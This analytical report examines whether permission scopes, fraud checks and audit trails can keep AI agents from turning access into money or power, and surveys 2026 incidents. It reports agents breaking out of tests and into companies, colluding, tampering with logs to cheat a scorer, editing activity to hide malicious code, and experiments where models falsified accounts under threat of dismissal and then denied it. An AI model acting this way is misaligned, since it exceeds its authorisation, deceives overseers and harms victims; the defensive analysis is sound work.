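| Whether scopes hold | Each agent gets only what its task needs | Firms widen access because it pays, and capable agents find security holes |
| Whether checks stay independent | Banks, suppliers and courts work separately from the agent's employer | AIs run the checks too, and may fail or rebel together |
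| Whether gains can be clawed back | Banks and courts can undo transfers | Allies can earn money honestly and hold property in their own names |
| Whether physical help can be obtained | Strangers ask questions, and building takes time | People can be paid, deceived or threatened, and robots may already be there |
| Whether assets are needed at all | Lasting power requires property, machines and people | Control of existing institutions, or coercion, may be enough |
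| Whether the checks will be kept | Organisations learn from failures and keep important decisions for people | Competition and a good record lead them to hand those decisions over |

These points matter more to some scenarios than to others. Karnofsky's headquarters scenario depends heavily on the AIs keeping their gains and finding physical help, so good evidence that banks and courts can recover what an agent obtains would weaken his argument. The same evidence would do little to weaken Christiano's argument, because in his scenario AIs already run the bank and the court's records. Christiano's argument depends mostly on whether the checks remain independent and whether people keep them in place. Karnofsky's also depends on this whenever his AIs need a compromised monitor to ignore what they do.

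## How far narrow permissions confine an agent

Lee's advice to give each agent only the access its task requires depends on scopes. A scope is the set of actions that a credential allows, and the system that receives a request enforces it. That system refuses a request for a file outside the scope whether the agent is misaligned or confused, so nobody has to judge the agent's motives.

### How a scope works

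Suppose an accounts payable agent has to pay a $4,200 invoice through a payment system that, like many, uses OAuth, a standard for granting software limited access. The agent proves its identity to an authorisation server, which looks up what the company allows the agent to do and issues a token, a temporary digital pass. The token can specify which system accepts it, which actions it covers and when it expires. The payment system checks the token and rejects any request it doesn't cover.

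Under least privilege, the agent doesn't inherit all the access of the employee it works for. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* gives the example of an acquisition specialist who can reach several document repositories. An agent that summarises documents in one of them may need to read a single dataset, but it doesn't need to modify records or query other systems.

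The agent should also have its own identity, as Microsoft's payables agent does. The company can then cut off the agent without locking out an employee, though a separate identity doesn't block anything by itself. Segregation of duties also depends on separate identities, because payment software can refuse a request from whoever created the vendor only if it can tell the agent and the employee apart.

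Credential expiry restrains a thief more than it restrains a misaligned agent. A thief who finds a 15-minute token in a log a week later can do little with it, but an agent that is still deployed can request a new token every 15 minutes.

Spending caps limit the loss directly, though a cap on each payment does little by itself. With a limit of $5,000 per payment, an agent could take $1 million in 200 payments in one afternoon. Adding a limit of $20,000 a day would stretch the theft over 50 days and give the company far longer to notice.

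For larger sums, a company can require approval before the payment instruction leaves its systems. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating enterprise agents, gives the example of a finance agent that may prepare a $75,000 payment but can't send it until the required approval is in place. The approval should cover one exact amount and recipient. Software can enforce this by computing a digital fingerprint of the amount, bank account and invoice number when the approver agrees, then comparing it with the fingerprint of the payment the agent tries to send. If the agent has changed the account after approval, the fingerprints differ and the payment fails. This check doesn't help if the approver accepted a convincing invoice from a false supplier.

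### Why real scopes grow wider than the task

Companies often skip these measures. *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August 2026 by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that early agent deployments put features and immediate value ahead of security. The post is based partly on public comments about the draft paper by Booth and colleagues.

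One common shortcut is for employees to share their passwords with agents. Another is to give an agent a long-lived API key, a fixed code that a program presents to use a service. Such a key doesn't prove who is presenting it, gives broad access to the service, and often sits unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under her account can impersonate her and do most of what she can. NIST regards these as decades-old failings with existing remedies, including short-lived tokens that only one system accepts and tokens tied to a cryptographic key, so that a thief can't use the token alone. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens.

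That diagnosis helps the skeptics because it blames much of the problem on poor practice. But the August post also warns that an agent with strictly limited access may widen its own permissions by exploiting a software flaw or finding a credential that someone forgot to delete. Some agents did exceed their authority in 2026. In October, NIST and two US security agencies published practices for handling such incidents, telling developers to restrict access but to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

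Permissions also widen over time without any exploit. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, calls this "authority drift". An agent picks up the access of whatever system it connects to, a developer adds a tool to solve an immediate problem, and nobody revisits a broad permission once the agent is working. Kovalsky works for the security vendor Netskope, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but his main example is a real attack. In August 2025, human attackers stole the tokens of Drift, an AI sales agent connected to its customers' Salesforce accounts, and used the agent's existing access to take data from more than 700 organisations.

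Delegation makes narrow permissions harder to enforce. A clerk might give a task to a planning agent, which passes part of it to a second agent, which then calls a payment tool. Tallam (2026) writes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing authorisation software typically considers only the most recent caller in such a chain. Tallam proposes that the last agent should be able to do only what the clerk and both agents are all permitted to do.

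For example, the clerk may read and draft invoices, the planner may also search for suppliers, and the second agent may draft and pay invoices. Drafting is the only permission all three share. But if the payment tool checks only the second agent, a clerk with no authority to pay can cause a payment. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In Tallam's own trials of the core software, the overlap rule held every time and each decision took a few microseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Tallam has not yet tested the full system with live agents.

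Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. An agent may need to read confidential files and to email suppliers, but if it reads a file and then emails the contents, it has leaked them. Software that checks each request separately will allow both actions. Tallam proposes that the software record what the agent has read and block certain messages afterwards. For an accounts payable agent, which reads bank details and writes to suppliers all day, such a rule would have to be precise to avoid blocking ordinary work.

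In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) tested how readily an agent uses access it doesn't need. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had five tools, including one that could run any command on the computer. Before Goel added any defences, it used that tool in 40% of runs when simple file tools would have been enough. In 90% of runs, it followed malicious instructions planted in a file. In the two other scenarios, where secrets were within reach of the commands or scripts it ran, it behaved unsafely every time. Simple defences, such as removing unneeded tools and hiding the secrets, substantially reduced the unsafe behaviour.

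Goel ran each scenario only ten times with defences and ten times without, so four unsafe runs out of ten could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Goel also assumed a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes. The experiment shows that agents use excess permissions even without bad intent, but a misaligned agent might avoid using them until it had something to gain.

Companies that can't predict what an agent will need often have it ask a person for more access. People tire of these requests, as Lee did with Claude Code. NIST compares this fatigue to what happens when attackers send login prompts until the victim accepts one. An agent can also ask for the user's password as part of a request for help, and then impersonate the user.

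In October, NIST published ten design tenets for agent identity. The tenets include giving agents minimal, temporary and revocable access, and keeping what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

### Anthropic's study of agent actions

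Anthropic's February 2026 study gives some idea of how often agents work under controls like these. It includes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from customers who build their own products on Anthropic's Claude models. Claude classified the calls from their context, with 80% classified as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% as having some human involvement. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

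That leaves about 200,000 calls with no visible safeguard. The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because when Anthropic's staff checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved but sometimes found a human where there was none. But a customer may review an agent's work later, or have safeguards that aren't visible in the call. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

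The study also examined Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. Half of the agent's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic counts these pauses as a form of oversight, but they offer little protection against a misaligned agent, which could proceed without asking.

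The data come from one provider and cover only a few months. Nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, and at most a few percent were for finance. Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from tests, and it believes many of the riskiest calls were security evaluations. Its sample also gives extra weight to jobs that take many steps.

For the question of conversion, the biggest limitation is that the 0.8% covers individual calls, not sequences of calls. At one irreversible call in 125, a job of several hundred calls could easily include a few, and a thief may need only one. It is also unclear from the percentages whether the irreversible calls came mostly from agents with safeguards or from those without.

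A survey by the security vendor Kiteworks was less reassuring. It found that 63% of organisations could not restrict agents to their intended purpose, 60% could not quickly shut down a misbehaving agent and 55% could not isolate AI systems from the wider network, according to Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*. The two sets of results are compatible because Kiteworks counted organisations and asked about particular controls, while Anthropic counted calls and accepted any safeguard. For example, a company might require an agent to ask before sending an email but be unable to stop it from misusing files it had already opened.

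### Three agents and a fictitious supplier

One way to keep scopes narrow is to divide a job among several agents. Felipe Fernandez, chief technology officer of the security company Fortinet Federal, recommended this to US agencies in October 2026, as MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports. Each agent would get only the privileges its own actions require. A company might divide accounts payable like this:

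| Agent | What it may do | What it may not do | Its part in a fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor agent | Create and edit vendor records | Match invoices or release payments | Adds a supplier that doesn't exist, with an accomplice's bank account |
| Matching agent | Compare invoices with orders and delivery records, and mark them ready to pay | Create vendors or release payments | Marks a false $9,000 invoice as matched |
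| Payment agent | Release payments for matched invoices | Create vendors or match invoices | Sends the money |

The agents can pay a fictitious supplier only by acting together. Each would use its own credential for an action within its scope, so every action would pass the permission checks. Tallam's overlap rule wouldn't stop the payment either, because no agent borrows another's authority.

The division still helps if an outsider tricks the matching agent with a malicious invoice, because the vendor agent has no reason to create the false supplier. Segregation of duties works among human clerks for a similar reason. A dishonest clerk has to find others willing to join, trust them and share the money, and any of them might report the plan. Three agents with a shared goal may have much less trouble cooperating, particularly if they are copies of one model. If each has a 5% chance of joining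 the fraud, all three join one time in 8,000 when their choices are independent, but one time in 20 when they always choose alike.

To judge the danger, skeptics need to consider what all the agents that might act together could do with their combined permissions, rather than looking at each agent's scope separately. Lee's division of work into proposal, review and execution protects the company only if at least one stage belongs to someone who would refuse to take part. Even if no one refuses, the agents in this example gain only a $9,000 payment to an accomplice, which the company might still recover.

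Several controls can stop this fraud even if nobody discovers that the agents are misaligned. The simplest is to prevent the agents from performing one necessary step, as Microsoft does with its block on new vendors. Staff who phone the supplier before lifting the block need a number from an independent source, since the accomplice could answer the one on the invoice. The company can also have warehouse staff record deliveries in a system that the matching agent can read but not change. For services, which leave no delivery to check, the manager who ordered the work would have to confirm that it was done.

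The payment system can itself refuse to pay any bank account that a person hasn't verified, even if the invoice is marked as matched. This rule should cover changes to existing records, or the vendor agent could redirect a real supplier's payments instead of inventing a supplier. A cap on payments to new vendors would limit the loss from any false supplier that passed verification. If a new vendor can receive no more than $2,000 in its first 90 days, taking $1 million in that time would require 500 false suppliers, and a person would have to verify each one.

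These controls work only if the agents can't change them. If a company lets another agent manage the agents' permissions, it should treat that agent as already having every permission it can grant, including the power to unblock vendors and raise the cap.

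## What the 2026 incidents of agents exceeding their authority show

In 2026, AI agents broke into companies, overran a website, sent false information to a police department and deleted a firm's database. Many of these agents were in tests of hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, so the incidents don't show how often an agent in an ordinary finance department would do the same. They are better evidence of what happens after a boundary fails, including how long people take to notice and how much they can undo.

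### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one worker to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure.

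The agents were trying to pass a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. It reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own test environment, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) calls the attack an offshoot of a larger effort, including attempts to tamper with logs, to make the test's automatic scorer accept cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

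The calculation that makes layers of weak checks look strong assumes that someone will stop an agent once it is exposed. At OpenAI, exposure repeatedly failed to lead to that. In late May, a team there saw an agent using a message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The responders traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. People who run hacking tests expect to see hacking, though, and a finance department that caught its payables agent scanning the network would be more likely to treat it as an emergency.

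Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach affected its data. OpenAI connected the breach to its agents only on 20 July, after another internal alert.

That day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported that the main family of models had been shut down by 23 July, then found one more version and stopped it on 29 July. Hugging Face had already made some of the stolen credentials useless by replacing them. Copied data are harder to take back, and the agents had put some private data in public repositories.

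On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model also used a key that earlier agents had left behind to gain administrator access. Durable power must survive attempts to revoke it, and this access had faced none before OpenAI began removing it the next day. The access also depended on OpenAI continuing to run the agents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the independent review does not cover this episode because OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events up to 13 July.

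### Break-ins that surfaced months later

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. It found that Claude models had compromised the real systems of three organisations, according to McKerchar's commentary for the security company Sophos, *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that a misconfigured test environment at another company had given the models internet access. One model recognised that it had reached a real system and stopped, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. The firm adds that Anthropic discovered the break-ins by reading transcripts, not from a victim's report.

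Even that search missed a batch of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth break-in only while gathering material for METR, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026).

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests by Irregular, a security company that was also testing models for Anthropic and Meta. According to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, Google's security chief said the model had mistaken the websites for part of the exercise and stopped in all three cases. Google learned of the incidents from Irregular, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* (2026). Scientific American reports that a Meta model also exploited a vulnerability at another company after a testing error put the model online.

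Gemini and one of the Claude models stopped by themselves, without a bank, court or security team making them. This is reassuring, but it is evidence about the models, not about institutional friction. A misaligned agent in the same position could have carried on, and nobody at the developer would have noticed for weeks.

Some of these agents had not been given hacking tasks. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that an agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public files on an Australian government Medicare statistics portal in June, apparently without reaching anyone's personal medical information.

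OpenAI's agents also overran DseWiki, a small German site for programmers, and used it to exchange information about benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) reports that they made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits over three months and fought the moderator who tried to remove their posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website* (2026) reports that outside researchers spotted the activity in August. In this case the agents kept a resource for months against a person's opposition, but it was only space on a small website.

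### Attempts that people and filters stopped

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access for a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

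AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of its security alert, and GitHub, which hosts the project, helped remove what the agents had left behind. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on people being vigilant.

The maintainer is a good example of the independent check that skeptics rely on, having worked for neither AISI nor the model's developer and being someone who would have had to deal with the bad code. We can't tell from one refusal how often other maintainers would refuse, especially if an agent had spent months making useful contributions first.

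In October, the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain the official answers to made-up problems, which it attributed to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. It also ordered them never to give up. About 40 of the agents began probing Epoch's real website, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Epoch's staff noticed, set up a decoy and gave the agents a way to write to them. In three hours, the staff received 36,411 requests and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees.

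Trajectory Labs then moved the tests to a copy of the site, but some agents realised it was a copy and returned to the original. The only theft of credentials that TecnoAndroid describes took place on a deliberately vulnerable copy. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the provider's built-in safeguards switched on, although Epoch hasn't verified the model. Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026).

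Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases on 9 October. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the department learned of it only from Anthropic. *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* (UA.News), citing anonymous sources, reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them.

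The spam filter worked without anyone suspecting an AI, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that downstream defences don't depend on identifying the attacker. It was an easy test, though, since the agent had left the name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic said these cases had "minimal real-world impact", but it has switched off internet access for all its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The police called the delay in telling them unacceptable. AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the White House has since told AI companies they must report and correct security incidents. OpenAI had published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September.

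### Damage in ordinary business use

The best-known case outside testing happened in April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The founder, Jer Crane, said the agent was doing a routine task when it hit a credential problem and found another credential with far more authority than it needed. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane's account in the AI Incident Database.

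Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's database, restored the data "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The disruption lasted more than 30 hours and effectively halted business for some of PocketOS's customers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

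PocketOS could not have counted on this. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support site, another customer asked for help after losing data on 13 April, and an employee replied that deletions made by the same route were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway changed its software so that customers can undo any such deletion within 48 hours. Lee expects organisations to learn from failures in this way, but the earlier customer's loss had not prompted the change.

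In another case, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in less than an hour, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), which cites the security firm Mandiant. Neither agent gained anything from the damage. Both acted too quickly for a person to intervene, so the only useful defences were limits set in advance and the ability to undo the action.

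### How long discovery took

The time between the first unauthorised act and its discovery ranged from hours to about seven months:

| Incident | First known act | Discovery | Who found it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's website | 20 October | The same day | Epoch AI | November |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | AISI's security team | 4 August |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face | 16 July |
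| Google's tests | May | By late July | Irregular, which told Google | September |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic | 9 October |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April | Late July | Anthropic | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | Anthropic | September |

Organisations monitoring their own systems made the three quickest discoveries, while Anthropic made its slow ones by reviewing old tests. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents involved different failures but had one in common: "they weren't being monitored".

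Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, has compiled a list of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

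This count comes from Manifold, a security vendor that benefits if companies worry about such incidents. METR, which sells no security products, had documented 44 cases involving major developers' agents when it called for independent investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's list includes faked results as well as break-ins, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

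The 70 days also measure time to disclosure rather than time to detection. AISI took three days to discover its incident and another week to publish it. For an organisation trying to recover money, the delay before discovery matters more. But the ledger omits every incident that nobody has found or admitted to, and those may well have gone unnoticed for longer.

Companies give much shorter estimates for their own systems. Help Net Security reports that 600 security chiefs surveyed by Trellix, another security vendor, said they took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. Even if those estimates are right, the agents at Hugging Face needed less than those 15 hours to go from one worker to administrator-level access.

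### What the incidents say about conversion

Most of these agents were trying to finish a task or pass a test. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour it disclosed in October "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Such an agent has little reason to keep its access once the task is over. An agent looking for the answers to a test also never has to get a payment past a fraud team or defend its ownership of a building. The fact that these agents kept nothing therefore doesn't show that banks and courts would have stopped them from doing so.

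Skeptics can fairly claim that ordinary precautions worked in several cases, even against some of the most capable models available. A maintainer refused the malicious code, Epoch's staff noticed the intruders, and Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials. McKerchar regards the Hugging Face breach as a containment failure that familiar security practices could have prevented. OpenAI says the guardrails in its public products would have detected the attack. Better monitoring and narrower permissions may therefore fix much of the problem.

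Skeptics can't attribute all the incidents to artificial test conditions. The agents that attacked Epoch's website had their built-in safeguards on, and PocketOS was a paying customer using a commercial product. Skeptics also can't treat the limited damage as proof that an agent seeking money or property would have failed.

The most important evidence for the other side concerns coordination, which Karnofsky largely assumed. Hundreds of agents in separate test environments found a way to communicate, shared what they had stolen and joined one another's attack, all without being told to. This weakens the hope that copies of a model will act as independent checks on each other. But the agents had similar tasks and were looking for the same answers, so they gave up little by cooperating. OpenAI had also trained the model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to collaborate with other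 agents. It is unclear whether agents with different employers and conflicting tasks would cooperate as readily.

Those who fear a takeover can also point out that some agents tried to cover their tracks, and that developers overlooked others that apparently did not. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, giving a personal view on Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. An agent that meant to keep what it took would have more reason to hide than one that posted its stolen credentials on a message board. It would also have to do things these agents never attempted, such as opening a bank account or finding a landlord, and the incidents provide almost no evidence on whether it would succeed.

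## Fraud detection and audit trails

The best evidence on how companies catch a thief with valid access comes from fraud by human employees, because the agents in the 2026 incidents were not after money. Fraud examiners call it occupational fraud when people use their jobs to enrich themselves by misusing their employer's assets. An accounts payable agent that paid a false supplier would face much the same checks as a dishonest clerk.

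### How a company catches an insider

Many checks on supplier payments compare records made by different people. In a three-way match, software compares the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice. If a company orders 40 chairs at $150 each and the warehouse receives 36, an invoice for all 40 is $600 too high, and the software holds it. The match offers no protection if one person can write all three records, and it is much weaker for services.

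In vendor checks, staff confirm that the supplier is registered and that the bank account is in its name. Software can also search for suppliers that share an address or bank account with an employee, which is a common sign of a shell company. That search would miss an AI agent's accomplice, who needn't have any connection to an employee.

Anomaly scoring rates each payment by how unusual it looks. A duplicate invoice number, an amount just below the approval limit or a recently changed bank account raises the score. According to the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, 82% of organisations use some kind of data analysis against fraud, most commonly anomaly detection and automated rules, each used by roughly half. The company's bank may also score the payment before releasing it. The bank usually can't see the invoice or the delivery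 record, but it may know that the receiving account has taken suspicious money from another customer.

After payment, staff reconcile the accounts by comparing the company's ledger with its bank statement. This exposes a payment that nobody entered in the ledger, but it doesn't expose the payment of a false invoice that an agent has entered correctly, because the two records match.

Internal auditors work for the company but should be independent of the finance department. They test samples of transactions and can arrive unannounced. External auditors give an opinion on whether the annual accounts are free of material errors, meaning errors large enough to influence a reader's decisions. They would not usually look for a theft as small as $90,000 at a company with $500 million in sales.

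### How 2,402 frauds came to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' latest "Report to the Nations", *Occupational Fraud 2026*, covers 2,402 cases that fraud examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected. Billing schemes, which include invoices from shell companies, lasted a median of 14 months and cost a median of $90,000.

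| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median months before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 |
| Automated monitoring | 3% | 7 |
| External audit | 2% | 18 |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 |

The 3% figure for automated monitoring probably understates its value. If software blocks a false payment, there may be no loss and no case for an examiner to report. Monitoring also caught frauds sooner than tips did. Companies that actively monitored their data had median losses 53% lower than those that didn't, although companies that invest in monitoring may be better run in other ways.

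Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, so employee tips exposed about 24% of all frauds. If agents replace the clerks who work beside a thief, the company loses some of its most likely witnesses. Customers and vendors can still report fraud, but an invoice from a fictitious supplier leaves no real vendor unpaid, so no vendor has a reason to complain.

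Each examiner described the largest case they had worked on during the period, so the losses are probably higher than in a typical fraud. Like the lists of agent incidents, the survey also omits undiscovered cases, and those frauds may have lasted much longer than 12 months.

### Ten thousand alerts for 95 frauds

Fraud is so rare among payments that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company makes 1,000,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. A detector that catches 95% of frauds flags 95 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 legitimate payments, it raises another 9,999 alerts. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or about 0.9%, are then real.

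Checking every alert at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year for one person. The reviewer would see about 105 honest payments for every fraudulent one. After clearing a hundred alerts, most people would expect the next payment to be honest too, which makes them more likely to approve a well-forged invoice. Reviewers may also not know why a payment looked suspicious. In the technology survey, only 6% of respondents felt completely confident explaining how AI models make anti-fraud decisions.

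A company can improve these odds by concentrating on risky payments. Suppose 20,000 of the payments go to new suppliers or recently changed bank accounts, including 80 of the 100 frauds. The same detector would flag 76 of those frauds and 199 honest payments, so about 28% of the alerts would be real. Alternatively, the company could run all 10,094 alerts through a second, equally accurate check. That would leave about 90 frauds and 100 false alarms, provided the two checks' errors were independent.

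A hurried thief is easier to catch because haste tends to look unusual. If someone creates a supplier on Friday and pays it $400,000 before Monday, fraud detection software can flag the new account, the large sum and the odd timing. A patient insider might pay the same supplier small amounts for plausible work until those payments are part of the normal pattern. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, quotes a finance manager in Canada whose colleague kept transfers just under the daily approval threshold. Nothing triggered a review until a forensic search compared transfers across many days.

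But patient theft is slow, and each extra payment gives an independent check another chance to expose the thief. The association calculates that the frauds in its study cost their victims a median of $9,400 a month. At that rate, an agent in one company would need about 89 years to take $10 million, which makes patient theft from a single employer a poor way to fund a takeover. Agents in 1,064 companies could take the same amount in a month at the same rate per company. Banks and the model's developer would be better placed than any one victim to notice the pattern, particularly when the agents tried to pool the money.

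### What an audit trail proves

An audit trail is useful only if nobody can alter it undetected. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a log in which each entry records the agent, the model, the time, the tool the agent used and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the instructions it gave that tool. Each entry also contains the previous entry's hash, and the organisation signs each entry with a secret key. If someone alters entry 500, its hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 501.

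This design makes old entries hard to alter, but anyone who steals the signing key could rewrite entry 500 and everything after it. Someone could also delete the newest entries without breaking the chain that remains. The company needs to keep the key out of the agent's reach and regularly copy the log somewhere else. Even then, the log covers only actions that pass through the monitoring system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may get around a guard placed close to the model by calling its tools another way.

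In the earlier example of three agents paying a fictitious supplier, a complete log would show what each agent did and which permissions it used, but not whether the supplier exists or whether the person who approved it read the paperwork. As Sure points out, logs can prove what happened without proving that a control was working before the payment took effect.

The log may also fail to show why an agent acted. In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*, Donald Kossmann, chief technology officer of the payment-dispute company Chargebacks911, says people wrongly assume that a technically authorised transaction always reflects what the user wanted. He recommends logging why an agent chose or changed a supplier. That would help with honest mistakes, but a dishonest agent could give a convincing false reason.

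*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that people be able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Shared credentials make this difficult. If two clerks and an agent use one login, the log may show that the login was used to change a supplier's bank account at 14:03, but not which of the three used it.

Separate logins solve only part of the problem when agents delegate work, because the payment system often receives only the last agent's credential. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, warns against letting a coordinating agent record only a summary of what other agents did. An investigator can't tell from an entry like "the agent decided X" which agent acted or who gave it the authority.

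### Whether agents conceal fraud or report it

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the job of a company's financial manager. The models could read and edit the company's financial files and had to report each year's results to the board. The company made a profit in 2020 and 2021 and then lost money for three years. The researchers instructed the models that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal, and made them aware that their work might not be fully monitored.

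The test covered four models, with five runs each. No model faked the results for the profitable years. Over the loss-making years, the number of runs with a faked profit rose from 7 of 20 to 10, and then to 14 in the final year. In 9 of those 14 runs, the model also overwrote the raw data. When the researchers later confronted the models with evidence, three of the four still denied changing the files.

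This experiment shows that some models will destroy financial evidence when they have a reason to. It doesn't show how often they would do so in a real workplace, because the researchers provided the motive and the opportunity. A company that kept a separate, read-only copy of its files could have discovered the changes.

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested what models do when the person in charge commits the crime. An agent monitoring messages at a fictional bank was told to protect the bank's profits and obey the chief executive. An employee found evidence of fraud, confronted the chief executive and then sent a message saying they were bleeding in the basement. The chief executive told the agent to delete the employee's messages.

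Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each of 16 models. The models suppressed evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, tried to get help for the employee or alert the authorities in 16, and did neither in the other 39. Behavior varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 deleted the messages every time, while GPT-5.2 tried to get help every time. Since the agents were following orders, the results are better evidence about executives using agents to hide crimes than about agents stealing for themselves.

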